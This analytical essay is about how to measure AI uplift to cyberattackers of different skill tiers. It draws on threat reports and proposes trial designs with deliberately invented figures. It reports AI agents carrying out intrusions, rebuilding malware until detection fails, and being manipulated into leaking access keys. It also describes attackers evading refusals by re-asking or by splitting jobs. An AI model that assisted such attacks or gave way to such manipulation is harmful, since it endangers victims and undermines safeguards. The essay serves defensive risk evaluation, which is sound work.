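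In the second half of the year, the use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a short summary of the study by Guru and colleagues, takes this as a sign that attackers are using AI deeper in their operations. But Guru and colleagues call the shift subtle and report that the concentration of AI use in the early phases of attacks stayed stable all year.

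The researchers judged skill by having Claude grade each user's prompts and tools. The grade covered the expertise the activity required, the user's own skill, how customized the tools were and how advanced the resulting capability was. It formed part of a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the threat the user posed, 35 for the help the model could give and 30 for actual or potential harm. Because these points are added, not multiplied, working malware with no known victim still gets a substantial score. Guru and colleagues note that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

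The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the next six, although better detection may explain part of the increase. Skill was a poor guide to risk. After the researchers removed skill from the risk score, the correlation between skill and the remaining points was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). Anthropic reported that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

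Guru and colleagues conclude that skill only weakly predicts how much uplift an attacker gets from a model. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the risk score never compares an attacker who uses AI with the same attacker without it. The correlation of 0.28 may also be low partly because a language model estimated skill from people's prompts, which is a rough measure. If half of the variation in the skill grades were random error, the true correlation would be about 0.40 (0.28 ÷ √0.5).

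The choice of accounts may also have made skill seem to matter less than it does among attackers in general. An unskilled user who did nothing very alarming was probably less likely to be investigated, so the unskilled users in the sample may have been unusually risky.

The user with the maximum score of 100 was a state-sponsored group whose espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques, as did some low-risk users. It differed from them because Claude carried out most of the work itself, from studying the targets to stealing passwords and moving through the targets' networks. Humans chose the overall strategy and directed the final download of the stolen data.

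### A hacktivist, two students and a criminal collective

By September 2026, Anthropic was seeing the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in the hacking cases used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos. The cases show what attackers can do with these models but not how often they do it, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones.

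In the smallest operation, one French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers in spring 2026, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. With Claude's help, the hacktivist developed an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, and used it successfully on at least four websites. The hacktivist also built a search engine over tens of millions of stolen records that let anyone look up people linked to the targeted political movement by name. The campaign ran for a month on stolen access keys, so other people paid for the AI.

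A second group, probably based in Changsha, China, included two undergraduates in computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted about fifty organisations, and its AI agents kept looking for software flaws while the members were away. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which the group confirmed in its own lab. One automated search of network devices produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, but it is unclear how many were real.

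Anthropic calls the Changsha operation espionage and notes that the public documents the group collected matched state intelligence priorities. The group is hard to place in a tier because students acting on their own could look much the same from outside as students working for a government.

The criminal cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Another broke into a software company, took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work. Anthropic says that people who direct such agents often may not understand the systems they are stealing from.

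### What the Russian operation gained

Anthropic's main example of a state attacker using AI is an espionage operation that it links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. Attackers used to need skilled labour to respond to each new detection, but this operation automated most of that work. A test that measures only whether a model can write an exploit would miss this reduction in labour.

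Anthropic concludes from these cases that intent now distinguishes states from smaller attackers better than sophistication does. The cases support this only in part. The Russian operation had a set of exploits for iPhones and compromised at least three companies that run hotel wifi, which let it pick out particular guests, such as Ukrainian officials and drone makers. The hacktivist mainly broke into websites and online services. AI did a lot of extra work for both, but their targets differed in difficulty, and the Russians seem to have known much more about whom to follow.

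Anthropic reports that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so the most automated operations did not always do the most damage.

### Google's six-hour case

The September 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) presents one attack as evidence that AI helps less-resourced groups. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker, probably after money, who had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems. The attacker then gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of written instructions. The resulting agents scanned other systems, solved technical problems on their own and collected thousands of passwords and other credentials. Planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours in total. ITPro reports that Google associates this pace with larger and richer groups.

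How much we can learn about weak attackers from this case depends on who carried out the attack. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* names TeamPCP, a group that has attacked major distribution services for open-source software since March 2026 and released malware that others can copy. SiliconANGLE mentions only a suspected financially motivated actor. If SecurityWeek is right, the attacker had less money than a state but plenty of skill, and the case shows an experienced group using AI to save labour. The six hours also don't include the time spent on the original break-in.

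Google found that states also use AI. SecurityWeek lists Chinese and Iranian groups that used AI to research targets and write messages in the victims' languages, and one Chinese group experimenting with automated exploitation. Many of these uses save work on reconnaissance, which a state's stock of exploits doesn't help with. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, describes advanced attackers as the ones starting to use agents, which doesn't fit well with the idea that AI mainly helps beginners.

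The clearest candidate for capability uplift is a zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* calls it the first such exploit the company has identified. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit first. The exploit counts as uplift only if the attacker couldn't have written one like it without AI, which can't be determined from the exploit alone.

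### The NCSC's forecast

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre can draw on more kinds of evidence than an AI company. Its assessment of how the threat will develop up to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. It can therefore cover attackers who never use Claude or Gemini, although outsiders can't check the classified intelligence.

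NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the centre's annual review, says AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors and "unlikely" to change their goals fundamentally. On the standard scale used by British intelligence analysts, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80–90% and "unlikely" roughly 25–35%. If the review uses this scale, it leaves a real chance that attackers' goals will change fundamentally.

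Gains in speed, scale and efficiency are mostly throughput uplift, which attackers at any tier can use. The judgement covers hostile actors in general and doesn't rank them by how much they gain. Attackers may also choose different victims without changing their goals. Anthropic expects cheaper attacks to make marginal targets worthwhile, so a gang that only wants money might start robbing companies it used to ignore.

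### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

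The thieves' main advantages were therefore patience and organisation, which high-tier attackers usually have. Most assessments measure how much a model helps an attacker who uses it, whereas in the one step that involved AI at Binance, the attackers exploited a model that the victim was using. Anthropic describes a smaller case of the same kind, in which a Russian-speaking criminal manipulated an AI company's automated testing system into handing over the access keys it held.

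Segal's argument has limits too, because the thieves could have used AI for steps that didn't require it, such as writing the interview scripts or studying the employees. An investigator working from the victim's records might never find out. The case is good evidence that a state-linked group can still carry out an enormous theft largely by older methods, but weaker evidence that AI saved the group no time.

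The number of attackers who use AI is also a poor measure of harm. The Russian-speaking criminal had hoped to make between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from one earlier intrusion. The Binance theft was worth about 2,500 times the higher figure.

### What AI companies can and can't see

An AI company sees only what happens on its own models. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately doesn't appear in any company's data, and when an attacker divides the work among several services, each service's data covers only part of it. The hacktivist used stolen keys, so the activity looked like that of the keys' owners, at least for a while.

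Skilled attackers are also likely to hide better. If 100 amateurs and 100 state operators misused a model, and its developer caught 60 of the amateurs but only 10 of the state operators, the developer would report six amateurs for every state operator. A rise in the number of weak attackers caught could also come from better detection, which probably improves fastest against careless users. One ShinyHunters affiliate, for example, exposed the address of a server used in the thefts.

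Other biases work in the opposite direction. Reports of notable cases favour spectacular attacks and leave out people who asked AI for help and got nowhere, although an amateur's failure is as much evidence about uplift as an amateur's success. The companies also have products to sell. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents attackers' shift to autonomous methods together with a Google security product. This doesn't make the findings false, but it is a reason to prefer detailed cases to general claims about how far AI has narrowed the gap between less and more skilled attackers.

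### Judging the attacker by the attack

Investigators used to infer an attacker's tier partly from how sophisticated the attack was, because an intrusion that looked like the work of ten professionals probably was. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of who is behind an operation, because an AI agent may have supplied it. Investigators who still rely on it will sometimes mistake a lone attacker for a state.

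An investigator who knows that an attacker used AI may also make the opposite mistake, assuming that the attacker had little skill and crediting the model with the whole result. A case report shows what the attacker achieved with AI, but measuring uplift also requires knowing what they could have done without it. If the investigator guesses that baseline from a label like "hacktivist", the estimated uplift depends mostly on the guess.

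Anthropic claims that AI turns low-level hacktivists into advanced attackers. The case of the French-speaking hacktivist shows in detail what this person did with Claude, but not what they could do before, which weakens the claim. The facts fit an experienced programmer with a political grievance about as well as they fit a beginner.

The skill grades in the study of 832 accounts have a similar problem. Claude's grading included the expertise that the activity required, so a beginner could get a higher skill grade by asking an agent to do expert work. Guru and colleagues sensibly removed skill from the risk score to avoid comparing the score with part of itself, but this doesn't correct the skill grades.

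Evidence from outside the attack is the best way to judge an attacker's own skill. The Changsha students' degree course, internship and job interviews are evidence of their abilities that doesn't depend on what Claude produced. They suggest that the students had real training but little professional experience, and were perhaps each close to RAND's OC2. For people at that level, a steady supply of possible zero-days looks like a large gain. An attacker's record before using AI would be better evidence still. An attacker's prompts can also help, if an evaluator looks at what the attacker does when the agent fails. A skilled user can usually spot the problem, while a beginner may only ask the agent to try again.

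### More attacks or new abilities?

Anthropic looks at uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. The evidence is fairly strong for speed and scale, which correspond closely to throughput uplift. The ShinyHunters collective was already known for large thefts, and Russian intelligence has employed capable hackers for decades, so neither needed Claude to break into companies. They used it to handle more victims at once and to replace detected malware faster. The Russian-speaking criminal, who had also robbed companies before, used agents to attack about thirty AI companies in four days by repeating one method with small changes.

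Depth is closer to capability uplift, but the evidence for it is weaker. The hacktivist's WordPress exploit and the flaws the students found in security products are good candidates, since many people with their apparent resources couldn't have done the same. RAND's retest with an agent makes uplift more believable, but nobody has tested what the hacktivist or the students could do without an agent.

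Higher throughput can also look like a new ability. Suppose each of the hacktivist's 42 targets would take a skilled person ten working days. The whole list would take 420 working days, or more than a year and a half, so one person would probably give up on most of it. A team of ten could finish in about two months. If AI lets one person finish in a month, that person can run a campaign that would have needed a team before, even though they may already have been able to carry out each attack alone.

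RAND's scale ranks whole operations, so this would be a move from OC2 towards OC3. A test based on single challenges would show the same person working faster but with no new ability. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to count individual break-ins or entire campaigns before using a real case as evidence of uplift.

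## Should an assessment target uplift to one tier?

A trial with human participants takes months, and each extra kind of attacker requires recruiting another group, so most evaluators have to choose what to measure. They could measure how much a model helps novices, organised criminals or states, check whether it lets attackers move up a tier, or test the model alone.

### Novices

People with a little hacking skill far outnumber experts, and a model can improve their results many times over because they can do so little alone. The Frontier Model Forum lists help for non-experts as one of the two thresholds on which AI developers are converging. Aguirre and colleagues also focus on newcomers, recommending that AI companies avoid enabling new would-be attackers while continuing to develop advanced cyber abilities.

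There are also practical reasons to target novices. They are easy to recruit, and they can do so little unaided that an evaluator can credit almost any success to the model. A company's ordinary safeguards also probably work best against them, so the company can do something about a bad result.

However, novices mostly attack small, poorly defended victims, so ten thousand of them breaking into home routers may do less damage than one gang breaking into a bank. A novice trial also becomes less informative as agents improve. If the agent does everything after a one-line request, the trial measures the agent's ability, which an evaluator could have tested without the novices for much less money.

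People who want assessments to target uplift to novices can answer that amateurs attack small victims partly because they can't manage anything bigger. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already, and some of those systems belong to large organisations. This is a fair answer, but an amateur who can rob a large organisation is no longer attacking like an amateur, so the argument is now about attackers who move up a tier.

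### Organised criminals

Developers rarely single out criminal gangs. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* surveys twelve company policies, and none of them describes a gang in its passages on hacking. OpenAI's comes closest, mentioning "professional hackers."

There is still a good case for focusing an assessment on gangs. They attack all year round, pick victims who can pay, and already know how to turn a break-in into money. If a model makes their attacks cheaper or more successful, the losses should follow within months, whereas a state might keep a new ability in reserve for years.

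However, gangs can already rent much of what they lack, so a model that writes their tools may save them only the rental fee. Other constraints, such as the need to launder money and avoid arrest, also hold gangs back, but they mainly limit the number of attacks. A gang that can't safely attack more companies can still succeed more often or demand more from each victim.

The five-person criminal group in Zhang's worked example has money and tools but knows little about its targets. Evaluators can't recruit real gangs, but they can use security professionals with similar skills. An evaluator worried about this group should let these participants return for several sessions and measure how much the model speeds up their research on a target. A test of exploit-writing alone would miss most of the help the group needs.

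### States

The best argument for testing how much AI helps states is that a shortage of experts has held them back. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons why cyber weapons have had mostly tactical effects when many people expected them to decide conflicts. Attackers couldn't predict what their operations would do, secrecy rules hindered them, and they couldn't assemble enough experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to change this mainly by easing the shortage of experts.

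The American think tank CNAS (2025) makes a similar argument about Ukraine. Cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion, although many experts had predicted a sweeping cyber offensive. Sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which makes them hard to coordinate with a military campaign. Suppose one attack takes 6,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people. If a model does two thirds of the work, the same three people can run three attacks a year.

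OpenAI's cyber thresholds do not specify a type of attacker. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), however, its researchers expected most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks and scale up their operations.

Measuring uplift to states can help an AI company decide how closely to guard a model's weights, and whether to give defenders early access and for how long. A large gain for states would be a reason to guard the weights more closely and give defenders more early access. A sceptic could object that the company can do little about a state, which may train its own model, steal one or open accounts through a front company, and that a test is a waste of money if no result would change what the company does. But a result could change these decisions even if it didn't affect whether the company releases the model.

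The argument from scarce experts is also incomplete. Sulmeyer lists three obstacles and expects AI to affect them unequally. If attackers still can't predict the effects of their operations, extra labour might let them conduct more espionage without enabling them to decide a war. A test that measured only hours saved would then overstate the risk of a strategic attack.

### Attackers who move up a tier

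An evaluator could instead ask whether a model lets attackers do what previously only the next tier up could do. Murray and colleagues cover one version of this, which they call target uplift, when they compare small and large victims. They found no simple formula for it.

An attacker who moves up a tier succeeds more often and does more harm with each success. These effects multiply, so total harm can rise enormously. Defenders also plan by tier. A company that has prepared for OC2 operations may have reasonably decided that no OC3 attacker would bother with it, but that would no longer be true if lone professionals started working at OC3.

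The main difficulty is deciding what counts as moving up a tier. A beginner who gets a professional's exploits, but not the professional's servers or knowledge of targets, has moved up in only one respect. To be more precise, an evaluator can identify which phase of an attack limits the lower tier, then check whether people at that tier can now complete it and whether something else stops them. This doesn't work for the strongest states, which have no higher tier to move to, so the evaluator would need a separate measure for them, such as labour saved.

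### No tier

The remaining option is to test the model and leave the attacker out. Google DeepMind's phase costs are one way to do this. The Frontier Model Forum suggests another, a set of "bottleneck assessments" that compare the model with other available resources on five jobs:

- planning an attack
- finding a zero-day exploit
- developing complex malware
- gaining further access within a system
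- attacking a hardened target without human help.

The user's skill may hardly matter for the last of these. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) separates an uplift pathway, in which AI assists a person, from an autonomy pathway, in which AI carries out the whole attack. It tests the autonomy pathway in 32 simulated environments. Specifying the attacker's tier would be odd for an attack that needs no skilled attacker, and impossible if the model attacks without being asked.

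*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) defends this kind of test on practical grounds. A full risk assessment would have to consider how easily attackers can adopt the model, how their resources compare with the defenders', and how much harm could follow. Because this is difficult, the paper recommends using the model's level of ability as a stand-in, for example on a scale like AISI's. Such tests are also fast enough to repeat for every new model.

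But it is hard to leave the attacker out of an assessment, because the tester still has to decide how many attempts to allow. The OpenAI researchers estimated that their 2025 open-weight model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage that many in private, for instance when searching open-source code for flaws. On a live network, so many failures would probably deter an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed. What the model can do in practice therefore depends on who uses it and where. Zhang similarly asks whether a test should count success within five attempts or a hundred, since the answer depends on the attacker's time and money.

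A tester can partly avoid this problem by publishing results for several budgets and numbers of attempts, so that readers can find the results that match the attacker they are worried about. This accounts for differences in money and patience but not in skill, because a run without a person can't measure how much a skilled person would add.

### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how much the choice matters. It uses the four factors from Murray and colleagues:

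yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

All the numbers below are made up.

| | Low tier | Middle tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10,000 | 200 | 10 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Chance of success | 0.1% | 5% | 30% |
| Harm per success | $50,000 | $2 million | $50 million |
| Yearly harm | $5 million | $400 million | $750 million |
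| Yearly harm per attacker | $500 | $2 million | $75 million |

Now suppose a new model helps each tier in a different way.

| Effect of the model | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Low tier succeeds ten times as often | $45 million |
| Middle tier succeeds 1.5 times as often | $200 million |
| High tier makes 1.2 times as many attempts | $150 million |
| 100 low-tier attackers reach the middle tier | About $200 million |

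The low tier's tenfold improvement adds the least harm, even though it would look by far the most alarming in an uplift study. The extra harm depends on the improvement multiplied by the harm the tier was already doing, which was very little for the low tier. Its yearly harm would have to rise 41-fold to add as much as the middle tier's modest improvement does.

The attackers who move up are only 1% of the low tier, but they add more than four times as much harm as the tenfold improvement across the whole tier. If one novice in a hundred can move up, a trial in which 78 novices use AI has about a 46% chance of including none of them (0.99⁷⁸). Even if it includes one, that person barely changes the average. An evaluator worried about this group should look at the best results as well as the average, or recruit people who are already close to the next tier.

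These conclusions depend heavily on the inputs. If each low-tier success does $500,000 of harm instead of $50,000, the tenfold improvement adds $450 million of harm, and novices become the most important group. This happens whenever the average harm per low-tier success exceeds about $222,000.

The estimate for the high tier is just as sensitive. If one in a hundred of the tier's successes caused $10 billion of damage, its average harm per success would roughly triple, and the 20% increase in attempts would add about $450 million in harm. Rare disasters like this are the hardest part of the calculation to estimate.

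Real estimates would be too uncertain to rule out any of these results. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers publish very little about their operations, especially failed ones, and that victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. The formula also assumes that nothing else changes. If the 100 newcomers compete with the 200 existing attackers for the same victims, or if the extra attacks persuade companies to improve their defences, the newcomers will add less than $200 million.

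The calculation is still worth doing before choosing a tier. An evaluator who favors novices because they gain the most in relative terms can calculate how much harm each success would have to cause to justify that choice, and judge whether the figure is believable.

### Turning a tier into a test

Once evaluators have chosen a tier, they can use its definition to set the test conditions. The table does this for OC2, RAND's level for a lone professional, to test whether a new model lets such a person do work that previously needed an OC3 team.

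| Part of the test | Choice for OC2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | People with about three to five years in security, but no exploit specialists | OC2 assumes one broadly capable person |
| Time | 20 working days, plus two days of practice | OC2 allows several weeks |
| Budget | $10,000 for AI, software and rented servers | RAND's upper limit |
| Tools | Their own computers and anything on public sale | OC2 has only personal infrastructure |
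| Access | None at the start | OC2 has no prior access to the target |
| Task | Weaponization against a practice system, followed by a full attack on a practice network | Weaponization is the phase most likely to stop OC2 |
| Baseline | Similar people with the AI models already available | Shows what the new model adds |
| Defenders | A security team that can detect and remove the intruder | Real companies may have one |
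| Decision rule | Fixed before the test | Nobody can adjust it to suit the result |

The evaluator should decide separately how skilled the operators need to be with AI. Someone with five years in security may never have run an agent, or may run several at once all day. The evaluator should choose one of these groups, or recruit both and report their results separately.

The practice days follow a suggestion by Zhang, who notes that participants spend their first hours getting used to the environment. A real attacker has usually done this already, so a test without practice time would understate what the attacker can achieve.

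The evaluator would follow Zhang's advice on prior knowledge and give participants in the weaponization task a description of the target. Otherwise, someone might fail because they researched the target too slowly, and the evaluator would learn nothing about weaponization. The full attack would then show whether the same people can combine all the phases.

The $10,000 budget will rarely run out. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest simulated network had a median cost of $168, and $10,000 would pay for 59 runs at that price. A report from 29 October 2026, listed on the research group Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*, gives a more direct example. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000, so an OC2 operation could afford about ten. Developing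 exploits is part of the phase that is supposed to stop OC2. How much a lone professional would gain depends on how much the researchers' own expertise contributed, which a trial like this one could measure.

Time and live attempts are tighter limits than money. Participants should be able to fail as often as they like on their own copy of the target, as a real attacker can. On the defended network, each failure should risk alerting the security team. The defenders should not know which participants have the new model, and every group should face defenders of similar skill, or differences between defenders could be mistaken for uplift.

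### Sample size, cost and the decision rule

The trial needs at least three groups: one without the new model, one with the public version and its safeguards, and one with the safeguards removed. With 30 people in each group and 20 days per person, it takes 1,800 person-days. At the $2,000 a day implied by Google's cost survey, that comes to $3.6 million, not including pay for the defenders. A large AI company could afford this, but the delay may be a bigger problem, since agents replaced chatbots within months of RAND's first trial.

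An evaluator can first run a cheaper test that targets no tier, giving the agent the $10,000 budget and a goal that an ordinary security professional could write. If the agent reliably completes weaponization alone, the evaluator already knows that anyone with unrestricted access can get past that phase. If it gets only part of the way, the tier-specific human trial becomes worthwhile, because a competent person might supply what is missing.

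An assessment's decision rule can matter as much as the tier it targets. Suppose 3 of the 30 people without the model complete the task.

| Successes with the model | Difference | Rough 95% range for the true difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | 0 points | −15 to 15 points |
| 5 of 30 | 7 points | −10 to 24 points |
| 8 of 30 | 17 points | −2 to 36 points |

One company might restrict the model only if the trial proves that it helps. All three ranges include zero, so this company would release the model even if successes rose from three to eight. A more cautious company might restrict the model unless the trial rules out a gain of 20 points. It would release the model after the result in the top row and restrict it after the other two, so two extra successes would change its decision.

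The cautious rule seems better suited to a dangerous ability, although with groups this small it will restrict some models that help very little. A model that passes may still be unsafe. As Zhang reports, the machine-learning professor David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A pass at OC2 would mean only that people like these, with this much time and money, did not gain much.

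A company could still choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results. To prevent this, Zhang proposes that an independent body record attacker profiles in a public registry before the results are known, much as economists register their trials. The same body would later check that the company tested what it had promised. The registry would leave out details that could help attackers.

The same method works for other tiers with some changes. For OC1, the operators would have little professional experience and would get five days and $1,000. For insiders, the operators would start with a valid password and an employee's knowledge of the company. A full OC4 test would need a hundred specialists for a year, which an evaluator can't hire, so the evaluator would have to run a smaller test, such as timing a few specialists on time-consuming tasks with and without the model. The evaluator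 should then report the hours saved.

### Who can get the model?

A model can help only the attackers who can use it. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has full access, which is a sensible worst case, but safeguards probably stop some tiers more than others. A refusal may make an amateur give up, but a skilled group can split a suspicious job into innocent-looking pieces, spread it over several accounts or use stolen access keys.

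States have access to advanced agents too. The Frontier Model Forum reports that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have all used them.

Differences in access can change which tier is most worth testing. Suppose safeguards in the invented example prevent 90% of the extra harm from the low tier, 50% from the middle tier and 10% from the high tier.

| Effect of the model | Extra harm without safeguards | Harm that safeguards prevent |
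|---|---|---|
| Low tier succeeds more often | $45 million | $40.5 million |
| Middle tier succeeds more often | $200 million | $100 million |
| High tier makes more attempts | $150 million | $15 million |
| 100 low-tier attackers move up | $200 million | $180 million |

A company deciding how strict its safeguards should be would learn most from testing whether low-tier attackers move up, because safeguards can prevent most of that harm. Safeguards can do little about states, so a high-tier test would be more useful for decisions about guarding the weights or warning defenders. The $180 million figure may be too optimistic, though, because people capable enough to move up are probably also better than most at getting around safeguards. If safeguards stopped only half of them, the figure would be $100 million.

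These differences between tiers largely disappear with open-weight models because, as AISI points out, anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. The safeguards may also be weak to begin with. AISI's testers got past the occasional refusals of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in an evaluation by SaferAI.

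Cost is hardly an obstacle either. AISI estimates that a long attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An OC1 attacker with $1,000 could pay for about 21 attempts with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, which protects defenders for now. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3. Tests earlier in the year gave somewhat lower figures. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that model about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also measured a gap of four months on short tasks, but nearly seven on its simulated networks. Real attacks are more like the simulated networks, so the longer gap may be the better guide,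 although AISI considers the network comparison weaker because it has only a few such networks.

The gap of six to seven months between closed and open-weight models limits how much harm a closed model's safeguards can prevent. If they prevent $180 million of harm a year, they prevent roughly $90 million to $105 million before attackers can get the same help elsewhere. A test of the closed model without its safeguards is therefore also a forecast of what amateurs will be able to do about half a year later, and defenders can use it to estimate how long they have to prepare. The forecast could be wrong in either direction. AISI warns that the past gap doesn't show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

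Developers of open-weight models have only one chance to do this kind of testing, and they also have to allow for attackers who retrain the model. OpenAI did this in 2025 by training its open-weight model to be better at hacking before deciding to release it. But Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published any description of the attackers they are worried about.
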